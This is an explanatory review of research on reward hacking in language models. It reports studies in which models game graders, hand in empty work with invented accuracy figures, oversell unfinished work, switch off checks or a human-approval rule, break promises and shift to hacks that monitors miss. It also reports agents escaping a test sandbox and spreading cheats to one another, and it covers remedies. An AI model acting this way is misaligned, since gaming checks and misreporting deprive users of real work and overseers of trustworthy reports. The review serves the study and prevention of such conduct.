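With the block in place, the developers read through the model's work and found that the hacking had effectively stopped. The model's average number of steps per task also rose from 50 to 130 during this training, which the report describes as a new ability to work on long problems. *Maco-RL* (2026) similarly reports that models in training retrieved fixes from a project's history or copied finished code from leftover folders until the researchers deleted both.

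Grade-chasing predicts the delays in these studies, because a habit cannot form until someone has tried the behaviour and been rewarded for it. It also predicts the search for new exploits, which resembles how pupils found another way to game their software after its designers slowed down the hints. An inborn tendency to hack should have appeared much sooner, at least in Qwen3-4B, which could easily produce most of the rewarded features. The Qwen block is weaker evidence of what the model was disposed to do, because it removed the opportunity, as New York did when it moved exam marking out of pupils' own schools.

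### More reinforcement and harder tasks

Developers seldom publish versions of the same model with and without reinforcement learning, so the effect of this stage on finished products is hard to isolate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) came close to isolating it by comparing two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share a design and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mostly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

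Thaman gave R1-Zero and V3 realistic programming tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program. Every task could be solved honestly, but shortcuts were available. In one, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work and noticed that the script never opened the program. It handed in an empty file along with plausible accuracy figures, and in its reasoning it described this as a sensible use of limited time. R1-Zero exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%, and the gap was large in all four types of task.

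Thaman calls this comparison observational, because the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. The examples V3 was trained on may have made it less likely to hack, in which case reinforcement learning would explain only part of the difference. Among models from three other companies, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also hacked more, but these models differ in many other ways too.

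Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with more data, less time and some false leads, but kept the same shortcuts. The median successful honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. The table shows five of the 13 models, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Exploits on standard jobs | Exploits on harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
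| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked at a higher rate on the harder tasks. For a single model that started near zero, the increase could be chance, but increases in all 13 are very unlikely to be. Each model had the same weights for both sets of tasks, so the comparison shows how difficulty brings out hacking but not how hacking forms.

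The school comparison fits the effect of difficulty well, since pupils gamed their tutoring software more when a lesson was confusing. In the appetite comparison, the taste for sugar has no obvious counterpart to this effect. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is weaker evidence for the school comparison, which predicts it, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect reinforcement learning to leave drives behind. The gap counts mainly against the version of the appetite comparison in which pretraining builds the drive, because the two models had the same pretraining.

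### What else a reward reinforces

A reward also affects behaviour that the developer did not have in mind. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues increased a model's reward hacking by training it on data that contained no hacked answers.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then had it attempt each problem ten times and kept only the honest answers, which they checked by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning. When they trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking, it hacked considerably more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left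 the instruction in during training, hacking fell.

The reasoning in the examples seems to explain the result. Half of the honest examples mentioned the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. In one, the model noted that it could build a workaround for the wrong tests, then wrote the correct program anyway. The model learned to think about the tests without being asked to, and this sometimes led it to hack. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, gives the model permission to hack during training. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, concludes that reward reinforces the computations that led to an answer as well as the answer itself.

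The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In those two models, the honest answers apparently had more effect than the suspicious reasoning. Readers of the post asked what would happen if the researchers trained on the answers alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a good test of the explanation. The researchers trained the models to imitate examples rather than using reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues write that the mechanism they studied is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

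OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' repeated mentions of goblins and gremlins to a special reward used to train them for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. The reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

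Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as other responses. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction, although OpenAI had never applied the reward there. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over, and then grew because developers reused the model's own answers as examples for later training. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its training examples mentioned many creatures, including raccoons, trolls and pigeons.

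Neither comparison in its simple form predicted these two results. Grade-chasing implies that a hack must earn reward before it spreads, but Azarbal and colleagues never rewarded a hack. Their result is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the red barn, in which different drives lead to the same behaviour. The goblins look like a taste, since they served no purpose and appeared where they earned no reward, but this taste came from lifetime learning. People can acquire tastes this way too, like the babies who came to prefer the face of a researcher who had given them something sweet.

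### Whether good character gets in the way

Developers also train models to be honest and to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether this training keeps a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. Their constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two are easy to measure because the original model had neither preference. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about the rules and on examples of good answers, and then used a judge to reward it for following the rules.

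The researchers then rewarded the models for hacking in coding tasks. The original model's hacking rate on the impossible short puzzles from *ImpossibleBench* rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to hack. Adding questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the training, did not reduce the hacking. On simple writing tasks unlike the coding ones, these models still hacked about half as often as the original, so some of the earlier training survived. The preference for the six cheeses also mostly survived, while the preference for America often wore off.

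A second experiment rewarded answers that helped with harmful requests if the request looked like a mathematics problem. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with character training had reached 60% by then and caught up after 120 steps. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm, so the rule itself does not explain it.

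The rules affected how the models reasoned more than what they did. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with character training argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The researchers could read these excuses, so a company might use them as a warning sign. But on one set of tasks, after the models were trained on hacking, automatic monitors missed more of the hacks by those with character training.

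Anyone who thinks of hacking as grade-chasing would expect rewards to override early training here, because cheating also spread at military academies with strict honour codes. If early training had built something as durable as an appetite, its effects should have lasted better under those rewards. But the test was severe, because the model was small by current standards and every coding task in the training could be hacked, whereas real developers try to keep such tasks to a minimum.

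### Training at the edge of ability

Companies now work hard to fix tasks that models can exploit, yet their models still hack, which is puzzling. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn offers some explanations and calls them speculative. One is that training on very hard tasks leads models to cheat even when the grader never rewards cheating.

A task that a model always passes or always fails gives no learning signal under the update formula. According to 1a3orn, research on training favours tasks that a model will probably fail on one try but pass at least once in 64 tries, and AI companies try to buy such tasks. A model therefore fails many of its attempts during training.

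Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside the company's model Claude that correspond to emotions. It suggests that these patterns may arise because training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits. They need not involve any feeling. A pattern that corresponds to desperation becomes active when the model repeatedly fails its tests. Researchers can artificially strengthen or weaken a pattern, a technique called steering. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Sometimes the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and composed.

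1a3orn then combines this with the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. Suppose the grader is perfect and rewards only honest successes. On a very hard task, the model may have been in a desperate state when it finally succeeded. The update would reinforce the desperation along with the success, and the desperation would lead to hacking later, when nobody is grading.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) used everyday stories that had nothing to do with hacking to extract an internal pattern for things going badly. In three open models, the pattern grew stronger as failures piled up, and on impossible or difficult coding tasks it rose in the steps before a hack. Weakening it moderately made a Qwen model cheat less, and worked better than weakening the pattern for desperation. Weakening it too much made the model misread failed tests as passed. But in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b,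 the pattern was about as strong when the model failed honestly as when it hacked, so in that model it may simply track failure, which comes before both outcomes.

The last step, in which training reinforces the desperation, is the weakest. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so training discourages whatever all eight attempts share as much as it reinforces it. If the model is equally desperate in its failed attempts and its one success, the update should leave the desperation roughly unchanged. The desperation would grow only if desperate attempts succeeded more often than calm ones, which is possible, since a desperate model may keep trying for longer. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues does not settle this, because they trained only on successes and had no failures to offset the reinforcement.

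Hard tasks can encourage hacking in a simpler way if the grader is imperfect. In the example at the start, where all the honest attempts failed, the exploit had an advantage of 0.875. On an easier task where six of the seven honest attempts passed, the mean would be 0.875 and the exploit's advantage only 0.125. Training therefore reinforces the same exploit much more strongly when honest attempts nearly always fail. Some hard tasks are also impossible by mistake. 1a3orn mentions an OpenAI audit of part of a well-known set of programming tasks, in which 18.8% had tests for features that the instructions never mentioned.

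1a3orn gives a second explanation, which doesn't depend on emotions or loopholes. A person who gets stuck can tell their boss, but in many training tasks the model has no one to tell, or is rewarded for admitting failure only on short tasks. The model may learn that stopping after a long effort is never rewarded, and so try anything instead. 1a3orn admits to having no direct evidence of how companies build these tasks.

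Another post, *We need to RL less*, explicitly compares reinforcement learning (RL) to school. It quotes a remark that a child who is "too smart for school" never has to learn to strain over grades and tests, which leaves room to develop in other ways. The post proposes training on tasks that a model passes in about four tries on average. One reader asked what would make up for the lost ability. If easy tasks teach less, a company will need more of them, and nobody has measured whether the total harm would be smaller.

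Research on schools gives this idea modest support. The pupils who gamed their tutoring software most had all started out weak, but other weak pupils never gamed it. Koretz's advice to set targets that schools can reach rests on a similar intuition. For language models, Thaman showed that models hack more while working on hard tasks. None of the work described here shows whether training on hard tasks makes a model more dishonest. To show that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model to the same ability, one on easy tasks and one on hard ones, and compare them on the same test.

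### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models increasingly work in teams, where they can learn an exploit from each other without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The tasks were programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test. The instructions always prohibited writing special code to pass the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Team members could open a file of their teammates' submissions, usually marked with whether the system had accepted them.

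The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

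Agents also cheated without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that didn't get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid explains the results mainly by social norms, since people also break rules more readily when they see others do it with approval. The labels mattered, but an agent that sees an accepted cheat also learns a method that works. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate, so most of the effect did not depend on having a teammate.

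In the largest experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheat. Over four rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well if the cheat had a label showing that the system had accepted it. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label.

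One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never joined in the cheating. It saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Claude models in general are not immune, though. Hu and colleagues showed agents code that models trained to hack had written for other tasks. After seeing ten examples, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied the settings-file trick in about 85% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%, but GPT-5.5 almost never did. The trick of quitting early spread much less. Hu and colleagues think this is because a settings file looks like a normal part of a software project, while a bare command to quit looks out of place.

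In another experiment, agents passed code along a chain in which only the first agent had learned to hack. On hard tasks, the hacking often continued after that agent had left. In one chain, it became more common at each step as the agents added more persuasive justifications to the code. Adding an agent to review the code reduced the number of hacks, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

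If reward hacking resembles grade-chasing, we would expect it to spread this way, because cheating also passed between classmates at the military academies. An appetite does not spread from person to person. But Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so they picked up a behaviour and not a lasting disposition. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rules.

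## Whether reward hacking outlasts the reward that taught it

A language model can keep hacking in three situations where hacking is no longer rewarded. The model may have stopped learning. It may have carried the habit over to tasks unlike those in its training, including some that nobody grades. Or it may keep hacking while developers train it further with a repaired grader. Only the third situation directly tests whether the habit depends on continued reward.

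### When the weights are fixed

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it. Whichever comparison is right, a habit of hacking then persists however much users complain.

A model with fixed weights can still pick up a habit within a session, as agents did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, and kept a memory of earlier games. Three of the five models cheated by finding the hidden answer, often only after several games, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but cheating still won the game each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would outlast the reward. Clearing the model's memory would also remove the habit.

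### Carrying the habit to new tasks

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained four models to imitate the answers in 1,073 short exchanges covering 35 kinds of harmless task. In each exchange, a user asked for something, such as an email or a simple function, and explained how they would judge it. The answer did well by that standard but was otherwise poor. If the user planned to check for polite phrases, for example, the email might be full of them and say very little. The researchers had filtered out dishonest or harmful answers. For comparison, they trained other models on ordinary answers.

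The models then hacked in new ways. When they could choose who would mark their work, they preferred people likely to overlook poor answers. When they had to write the function that calculated their own reward, they tended to write one that gave the maximum. One trained model tried to cheat in 94% of its chess games, where cheating required studying the chess program's code and faking a win. When the researchers told it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 27% before training. The comparison model had similar trouble, so training on single replies probably made both worse at long tasks.

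These models learned by imitation, and nearly all the new tests had an obvious measure of success. The experiment therefore shows the models carrying a habit from one grader to another. Khursheed and colleagues found something similar after reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack on tasks where they could use software tools also hacked on tasks without tools.

Reward hacking does not spread to every kind of task. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. The models found many of the loopholes without being told about them, and gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more than before on new tasks, but mainly on coding tasks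 or where they could easily guess how the score worked. In one maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated its score. It seldom looked, but it exploited the file when it did.

This pattern fits grade-chasing better than an appetite for hacking. A student who works for marks has little reason to game an ungraded task, while one who enjoys gaming tasks has a reason to do it either way. But almost all the training tasks involved software, which may be why the habit stayed narrow. Yudelson and Ivanov also think longer or better-tuned training might have spread it further.

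### Everyday work

Outside training, a coding agent usually has no score to raise, but it can still make its work look better than it is. In August 2026 the AI research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff. Transluce looked for overselling, which means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the work without permission, for example by switching off a failing test.

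A language model judged each session against detailed rules, and a second model argued against every verdict of severe misbehaviour. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In one session, an agent had to interview a user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each and saved them as the user's own. In another, an agent removed the rule that a person must approve changes to the main code, added its own changes and then put the rule back.

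These agents seem to have acted as if finishing mattered more than doing the job properly, which is what we would expect if rewards in training had taught them to. The study cannot show that those rewards were the cause, because Transluce did not compare agents that had been rewarded for hacking with agents that had not. Agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic". People in a hurry do the same, so the agents may have learned this from human text. An agent may also treat the user's approval as a kind of grade, in which case the sessions were not free of graders.

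The rates also depend on the setting. One user's sessions contained almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's detailed code review rules gave agents more to break. Many other sessions had no checks to evade. The judge had access only to the record of each session, not the whole codebase, so it could not always assess how much a skipped test mattered.

### Whom a model tries to please

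A model that does what users want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

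The researchers used a language model to write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts, about trivial matters of programming style. One was how to build a list in Python, where a loop over several lines and a one-line form called a comprehension are both correct. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to comprehensions while users preferred loops. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

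They trained one copy of a model on each set, with about 9,200 documents per copy, and gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their basic measure was

*gap* = *a* − *b*

where *a* is how often the first copy used comprehensions and *b* is how often the second did. If the copies used them 90% and 10% of the time, the gap would be 80 points, and the model would be siding strongly with the grader. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The documents described what the grader and users liked but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

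The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned of an invented European law that favoured comprehensions, and inferred that the leaders must want them too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

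They then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where editing the test files earned reward. These are apparently the ones Yudelson and Ivanov describe. The table shows the gap for comprehensions on short programming tasks, where positive numbers favour the grader. The average covers the grader's conflicts with users, OpenAI's leaders and European law.

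| Model and conflict | Original model | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 points | 83 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, average | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 points | 7 points |
| Kimi K2.5, average | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files or any other exploit. The models had learned to get past one kind of grader, and they now changed their programming style to suit a preference they had encountered only in documents. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to hack.

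Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while results for conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others.

Another experiment tested whether the model would break a promise, which matters more than programming style. The model needed a forbidden tool to finish a task, and could get access to it only by promising a supervisor not to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished at all costs. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of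 the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after the first set. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leaders no longer wanted it.

### A taste for marks

Grade-chasing would produce this flexibility. A student who hears that a new professor gives high marks for footnotes will start adding them before earning any marks for them, and will drop them again for a professor who finds them tedious. A fixed taste is less responsive to such information. Someone who likes sweet food will not begin to enjoy bitter food after reading that experts recommend it. If Redwood's models had acquired only a fixed taste for editing test files, documents about a grader's views on comprehensions should have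 made little difference to them.

However, an appetite can keep the same aim while the means of satisfying it change. The rats that lacked salt went straight to a lever they had always avoided, because they had learned to associate it with salt. A model with a fixed appetite for the grader's approval would likewise adopt whatever style it thought the grader liked. Højmark and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The result is evidence against a fixed taste for particular exploits, but it does not show whether the wish to please the grader would fade if pleasing it no longer brought any benefit.

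The gap could also have grown for more ordinary reasons. Later versions of o3 might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. The researchers examined these possibilities and found that none adequately explained the increase, but they had only one training run to study. Redwood's models had long practice with automatic tests, which may have made documents about automatic graders easier to recall while writing code. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Random variation between rounds of document training is a less likely explanation, because results stayed within six percentage points when the researchers repeated one setting five times with slightly different documents.

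Yudelson and Ivanov prefer a different account, in which hacking training teaches a set of tricks and some readiness to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have increased hacking fairly evenly wherever there was a score to exploit, but the increase was uneven. However, a set of tricks for defeating tests does not explain a switch from loops to comprehensions. The two results are compatible if the models follow a grader's preferences when they have information about them, but seldom look for that information.

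### Why training can miss a rare hack

Repairing the grader does not automatically remove a hack, because training can penalise only what the model actually tries. Suppose a model uses a certain exploit in 1% of its attempts. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077

or about 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, no attempt contains the exploit and the update does not penalise it directly.

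Even when the exploit appears, training may not penalize it. The exploit fails after the repair, but *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. The exploit is therefore penalized only if another attempt in the group succeeds. That is nearly certain on an easy task. On a task so hard that only 1% of honest attempts succeed, about one group in 190 contains both an exploit and a success. Models are also more likely to hack on harder tasks, so developers get the penalty least often on the tasks where they most need it.

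The simple model from earlier, in which a single number sets the odds of an exploit, gives an idea of how slowly the last exploits disappear. The table assumes that honest attempts always pass, exploits always fail and the step size is 1.

| Fall in the hacking rate | Average number of groups needed |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 1% | About 120 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | About 10,000 |

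Each tenfold reduction in the exploit rate takes about ten times as long as the last, because training can penalise the exploit less often as it becomes rarer. Developers who stop at a rate of 1% may be satisfied with their test results, but a model that later encounters the same loophole a million times would exploit it about 10,000 times.

Real training also has indirect effects, which can help or hurt. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses how a model can stop producing rare correct answers. Training makes the successful answers in a sampled group more likely, which can make answers that weren't sampled less likely, even good ones. A rare hack could disappear in the same way, even if nothing penalises it.

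What a model learns on one task can also affect its behavior on another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a model that shares what it learns across tasks with separate models that each learn one task. In one set of experiments, the shared model's hacking rate ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the conditions, while the separate models always hacked less than they had at the start. Many developers also penalize a model for drifting too far from its original version. In one case, this penalty cancelled a reduction in hacking that sharing had produced and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

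A hack that survives at a low rate is poor evidence that a model has an appetite for hacking, because a model that rarely tries the hack has few chances to unlearn it. Similarly, extinction fails in a rat that almost never hears the tone, because the rat cannot learn that the tone no longer brings food. The comparison with grade-chasing would be weaker if a hack was common when developers repaired the grader and stayed common after failing thousands of times while honest attempts succeeded.

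A model could still aim to please the grader even if all its hacks disappeared. Once honest work scores best, a model whose only goal is a high score will work honestly, just as a student who cares only about marks may stop copying when the teacher starts checking. The repaired grader will then have nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model what the grader now rewards without changing its reason for behaving well.

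### A learner that rewards itself

A small simulation shows how a learned goal could become as lasting as an appetite. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a simple program, not a language model, to move around a grid of 25 squares with obstacles. A simulated caregiver gave the program a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The program lost 0.045 for each step forward.

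After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left and the rewards stopped, but the program kept learning. It soon stopped reaching the green square. The comparison with grade-chasing predicts this, but the test made it fairly likely anyway, because each step still carried a penalty and walking to the square no longer earned a reward. A habit without such a penalty would be less likely to fade.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another version of the program a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the missing rewards. This version kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After practising with one obstacle, it also improved by itself on grids with five, and did better than a copy with fixed weights.

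The program learned its goal from rewards within its own lifetime, as a student learns to want marks, but the goal lasted without them, as a sweet tooth does. A disposition that survives retraining therefore need not have been there from the start. The internal copy could also go wrong as Yudkowsky and Soares expect appetites to. When the researchers trained it on only a twelfth of the data, the program found that walking in certain loops earned it plenty of internal reward, and it reached the green square less often.

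The researchers built this second network on purpose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model's score comes from an outside grader, and the model does not generate its own reward when that score stops. Something similar might arise when developers let a model grade its own work or reuse its answers as training examples. OpenAI thinks such reuse made mentions of goblins more common.

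## How reward hacking is trained out of models

Most remedies for reward hacking change the reward, either by closing loopholes or by penalizing a model for using them. Others keep the reward the same and change what the model learns from it. AI companies combine several remedies and publish few details, so the clearest measurements come from experiments on smaller models.

### Repairing the tasks

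If only honest work can pass, training can't reinforce hacks. Qwen's developers came close to this when they blocked downloads of finished fixes, as did New York when it reformed exam marking.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained one model only on programming problems that offered no way to hack. The model did not learn to hack, but it improved only slightly at a different task, the one the researchers cared about. Developers who remove every exploitable task from training may also remove practice their model needs.

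Developers also have to know about a loophole before they can close it, and models now find loopholes far outside the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

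Improving the grader has little effect on a model that is no longer being trained. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents with fixed weights saw a teammate's cheat accepted, then moved on to a new problem with no earlier work to copy. There, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. In Vaid's large networks, by contrast, every agent followed the rules on the second problem. Even when a model is still being trained, training is slow to remove a hack that the model seldom tries, because it can penalise only the attempts that the model samples.

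### Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches

Where loopholes remain, developers can use a monitor to look for reward hacking. The monitor may be a simple program that searches for suspicious commands or a second language model that reads each attempt. Developers can then lower the scores of flagged attempts or exclude them from training.

If the monitor misses some kinds of hack, a penalty can push the model towards those. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven use a hack the monitor can detect and one uses a hack it can't. Without a penalty, all eight score 1, so every advantage is zero and the weights stay the same. If the penalty cuts the scores of the seven detected hacks to 0, the mean falls to 0.125 and the undetected hack gets an advantage of 0.875, so training strongly reinforces it.

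Ward and colleagues showed this happening in Qwen3-8B. The model played a number game in which it might have to make 38 from 3, 5 and 7, using each number once (5 × 7 + 3). It submitted its answer and the program that checked it, and got full marks if the answer passed. It could cheat by replacing the checker with one that always passed, by removing the rule against using a number twice, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only a replaced checker.

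Without a remedy, the model came to replace the checker in most of its attempts. With a penalty, it stopped doing so completely, but it removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of attempts. The monitor did not detect these removals, so the hacking rate it measured was zero. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

The researchers found the same problem in six simpler tests with a very small model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer scored 1, and each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" added 0.1. The monitor could spot every one of these words except "indeed". Training with a penalty produced a model that consistently said "indeed". Across the six tests, filtering out the flagged attempts also left models that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed.

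Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors where penalties would fail, so these experiments do not show how often the problem arises in real training. But the result matches the behaviour of the pupils who got round the delay on their tutoring software's hints.

Warnings can also shift cheating from one method to another, even without training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution on the internet. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under a warning than without one, and cheating shifted from searching the internet towards probing the systems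 that ran the test.

### Putting the hack where developers can delete it

Gradient routing lets a model learn to hack, but is meant to confine what it learns to a part of the network that developers can later remove. Ward and colleagues tested a version called GRAFT. They froze the original model and added two small sets of neurons to each layer, one for wanted behaviour and one for hacking. The model used both sets while it attempted tasks. When a monitor flagged an attempt as hacking, training changed only the hacking set; otherwise it changed both. They also trained the wanted set by itself on tasks without loopholes, so that it would work alone. At the end, they deleted the hacking set.

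The monitor never affects the score, so in the group of eight above, the detected hacks would still score 1, the same as the undetected one. Training therefore does little to move the model from hacks that the monitor catches to hacks that it misses.

In the number game, the model replaced the checker in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and hardly ever hacked afterwards. On a version of the game that offered no way to cheat, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The researchers also added both sets of neurons to a model, trained both on everything and then deleted one set. That model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the routing mattered as well as the deletion.

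Ward and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate worked examples of programming tasks. Half of the examples contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the trained models 99 new tasks and told them to look for ways to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. A model trained only on honest examples cheated about 30% of the time, and one with the extra neurons but no routing cheated about 80% of the time. The researchers point out that users do not always want a model to refuse when told to hack. Without the instruction to cheat, most of the methods kept hacking below about 5%, and GRAFT had no clear lead. The experiment included only one training run per method.

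GRAFT also has drawbacks. Some useful skills may end up in the neurons that developers delete, and GRAFT models often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. If undetected hacks have little in common with the detected ones, the model may learn them in the neurons that remain. In some settings the model hacked in every attempt, so training had no honest attempts to reinforce. Ward and colleagues also used simple rules as monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments, whereas a company would probably use a language model.

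GRAFT arranges in advance for reward hacking to depend on one part of the network, so that this part can be deleted. It therefore cannot help with a model that has already learned to hack in the ordinary way. Schools have no equivalent, because nobody can delete the part of a pupil that games tests. The nearest parallel is in cats, which could lose their taste for sugar because it depended on one receptor.

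### Giving permission

Developers use inoculation prompting to limit what a model learns from reward hacking. During training, they add a statement to the prompt that makes the hack acceptable, for instance that exploiting the tests is allowed, and they remove it before deployment. Reinforcing a hack that breaks the rules may also make the model more willing to break rules in general, and the added statement is meant to prevent this by making the hack consistent with the model's instructions.

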